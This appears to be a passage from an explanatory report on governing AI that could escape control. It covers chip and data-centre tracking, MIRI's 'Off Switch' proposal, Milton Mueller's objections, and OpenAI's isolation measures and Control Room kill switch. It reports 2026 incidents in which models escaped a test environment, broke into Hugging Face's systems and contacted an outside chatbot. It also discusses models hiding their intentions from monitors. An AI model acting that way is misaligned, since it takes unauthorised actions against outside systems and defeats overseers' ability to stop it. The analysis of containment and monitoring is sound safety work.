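The formula also treats every success as equally serious. A brief gap that lets one message through is much less useful to an AI system than one that stays open long enough to transfer a complete set of weights, and a copy that gets across still needs a machine capable of running it.

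### Counting chips instead of cables

The main alternative to closing networks is to control the machines an escaped system would need. Developers train the most advanced models on very large numbers of specialised chips, and a few companies make nearly all of those. Because the chips are physical goods, governments can try to trace them through their buyers and delivery addresses. The data centres that hold them need large buildings, cooling equipment and a great deal of electricity, so they are much easier to find than every link between tens of thousands of networks. A government that knows where the machines are can order the owner to stop a program or cut the power without shutting down the rest of the internet.

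This argument is strongest for training, because running a finished model takes far less hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit in the memory of 13 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. Data-centre servers commonly hold eight chips, so two could hold the model, and two servers are easy to overlook among the thousands in a commercial data centre. Smaller models need even less hardware, and the smallest run on a laptop.

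No AI model that runs on a laptop today could plausibly do what Vermeer's scenario requires. Whether that remains true depends on how capable developers can make smaller models. The more capable those become, the more machines a government would have to monitor, until it was watching ordinary computers instead of a limited number of industrial sites.

Developers could also spread training across several smaller sites, which a rule that applied only to data centres above a certain size might miss. A register of chips would be more likely to reveal such a project, because it would still need about as many chips as one at a single site. The sites would also have to exchange a lot of data during training, so the links between them might attract attention, though researchers have found ways to reduce that traffic.

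### A switch to halt AI development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, wants governments to build this kind of control before they need it. Its 2025 paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls the necessary technology, laws and institutions an "Off Switch". Governments could use it to impose a "Halt", a worldwide ban on developing and deploying the most advanced AI until researchers had good reason to believe that work could resume without catastrophe. This might take decades, according to the paper.

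MIRI favours an eventual Halt, but argues that people who don't should still support the Off Switch, because the world should at least be able to stop AI development if it decides to. The same powers to monitor and restrict AI projects would help with other threats to national security.

MIRI's Off Switch would work mostly before a system escaped, whereas Vermeer's methods come afterwards. It would still be useful in Vermeer's scenario because officials would already have a record of where the large computers were and who could turn them off, though the record would not show which machines the AI was using.

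*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), also from MIRI, examines what several such plans would need. All of them depend on substantial control over computing power, by tracking chips, restricting their manufacture or monitoring data centres. Monitoring at data centres is fairly close to ready, but limits built into chips and ways to monitor consumers' computers are not. Most of the plans rely on at least some methods that are still at an early stage.

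The paper recommends that governments start tracking AI hardware soon, because tracking will only get harder. The experience of China and Russia supports this. China set its gateway rules while its internet was tiny, while Russia had to add filters to a large existing network. AI chips have already spread to many countries, so the task of tracking them looks more like Russia's. But only a few producers make the chips, so a government that can influence them could track new chips even if it no longer knew where the old ones were.

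### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology who studies internet governance, thinks efforts to govern AI start from a mistake. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024), he describes what people call AI as a worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software, and rejects "AI" as a useful name for what governments want to control. Mueller's *It's just distributed computing* adds that machine learning covers many different applications, and uses three case studies to argue that large ones have existed since the rise of the internet and raised the same worries then.

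If this is right, nobody can draw a clear line between governing AI and governing computing in general. Mueller's conference summary of *Rethinking AI Governance* concludes that many proposals to govern AI are either unworkable or require an extraordinary centralisation of power, which could be used against the people who proposed it.

The argument is strong against closing networks. An AI system's traffic uses the same cables, protocols and companies as everyone else's, so a government that wanted to stop it at the network would also have to control what everyone else could send. Russia began by blocking particular sites and apps, but by 2026 it was limiting millions of phones to an official list of permitted ones.

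It is less convincing as an argument against all control. A technology can be hard to define and still depend on something that governments can count. Customs officers already apply export controls to particular chips without having to define AI. But MIRI's plans go well beyond customs checks, and Mueller's warning about power is a fairly strong objection to them. A body that could stop any large computing project in the world could also use that power for reasons unrelated to safety, and MIRI's supporters would have to explain who could prevent that.

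Mueller also disputes the danger itself, arguing in *The Myth of AGI* that fears of artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities at or above the human level) rest on three connected fallacies. The incidents of 2026 make it harder to dismiss loss of control as merely theoretical, since AI agents took actions that their developers had tried to prevent. But those incidents don't establish that an AI system could survive on its own around the world, as Vermeer's scenario assumes.

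### Stopping a model where it runs

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's models got out of an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports a series of disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic and others about models that attacked outside systems or took other unauthorized actions there. These incidents led OpenAI to close the network on a much smaller scale, around the machines on which it trains its models.

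In August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold. Under a new alarm procedure described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitoring tools would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Staff would then have to pause the run unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

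In the next serious incident, on 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. Somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI then halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

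After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI left a few connections open for routine purposes, then set its own AI agents to look for weaknesses in them. The agents found weaknesses in almost every connection. A national network limited to an approved list of services has the same problem, because each service that stays open is a possible way out. By the time training resumed, OpenAI had cut these models off from the live internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that several layers of isolation now surround the training machines, and that teams of the company's strongest models continually test them.

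A research cluster is far easier to isolate than a country. One company controls every machine and cable in it, and no shops or hospitals stop working when it goes offline. The company also has less need to recognise bad traffic, because no traffic should cross between the cluster and the internet.

OpenAI has also built a faster way to stop a model, a central system called *Control Room* that lets staff halt a model's output within 35 seconds of deciding to do so. Each research job has its own number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing more output, so stopping a job doesn't depend on the job obeying a shutdown instruction. Output also stops if Control Room fails.

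The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order. Under the August procedure, staff could take up to an hour after the first detection to decide, so most of the delay would come before the order. Faster switches will not help much if people hesitate, as they did in September, or if the monitors detect nothing.

Detection depends partly on models writing down their reasoning honestly. Fortune cites research at Anthropic and elsewhere which found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

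This is one reason OpenAI relies on several layers of protection. If three layers each miss one dangerous action in a hundred, and their failures are independent, all three will miss only one in a million. If the same trick defeats all three, they could together miss as many as one in a hundred. Calculations about safeguards, like those about leaks, can therefore go wrong by assuming that failures are independent, but with safeguards a shared fault makes the result worse.

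A model also stops being isolated when it is put to use. OpenAI's staff can give an internal model access to the wider internet, the company's code and its messaging system, and customers later use released models for work online. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring it. OpenAI requires a safety review before each of these steps. However, its rules cover only its own models, and Control Room cannot stop a copy on someone else's machine.
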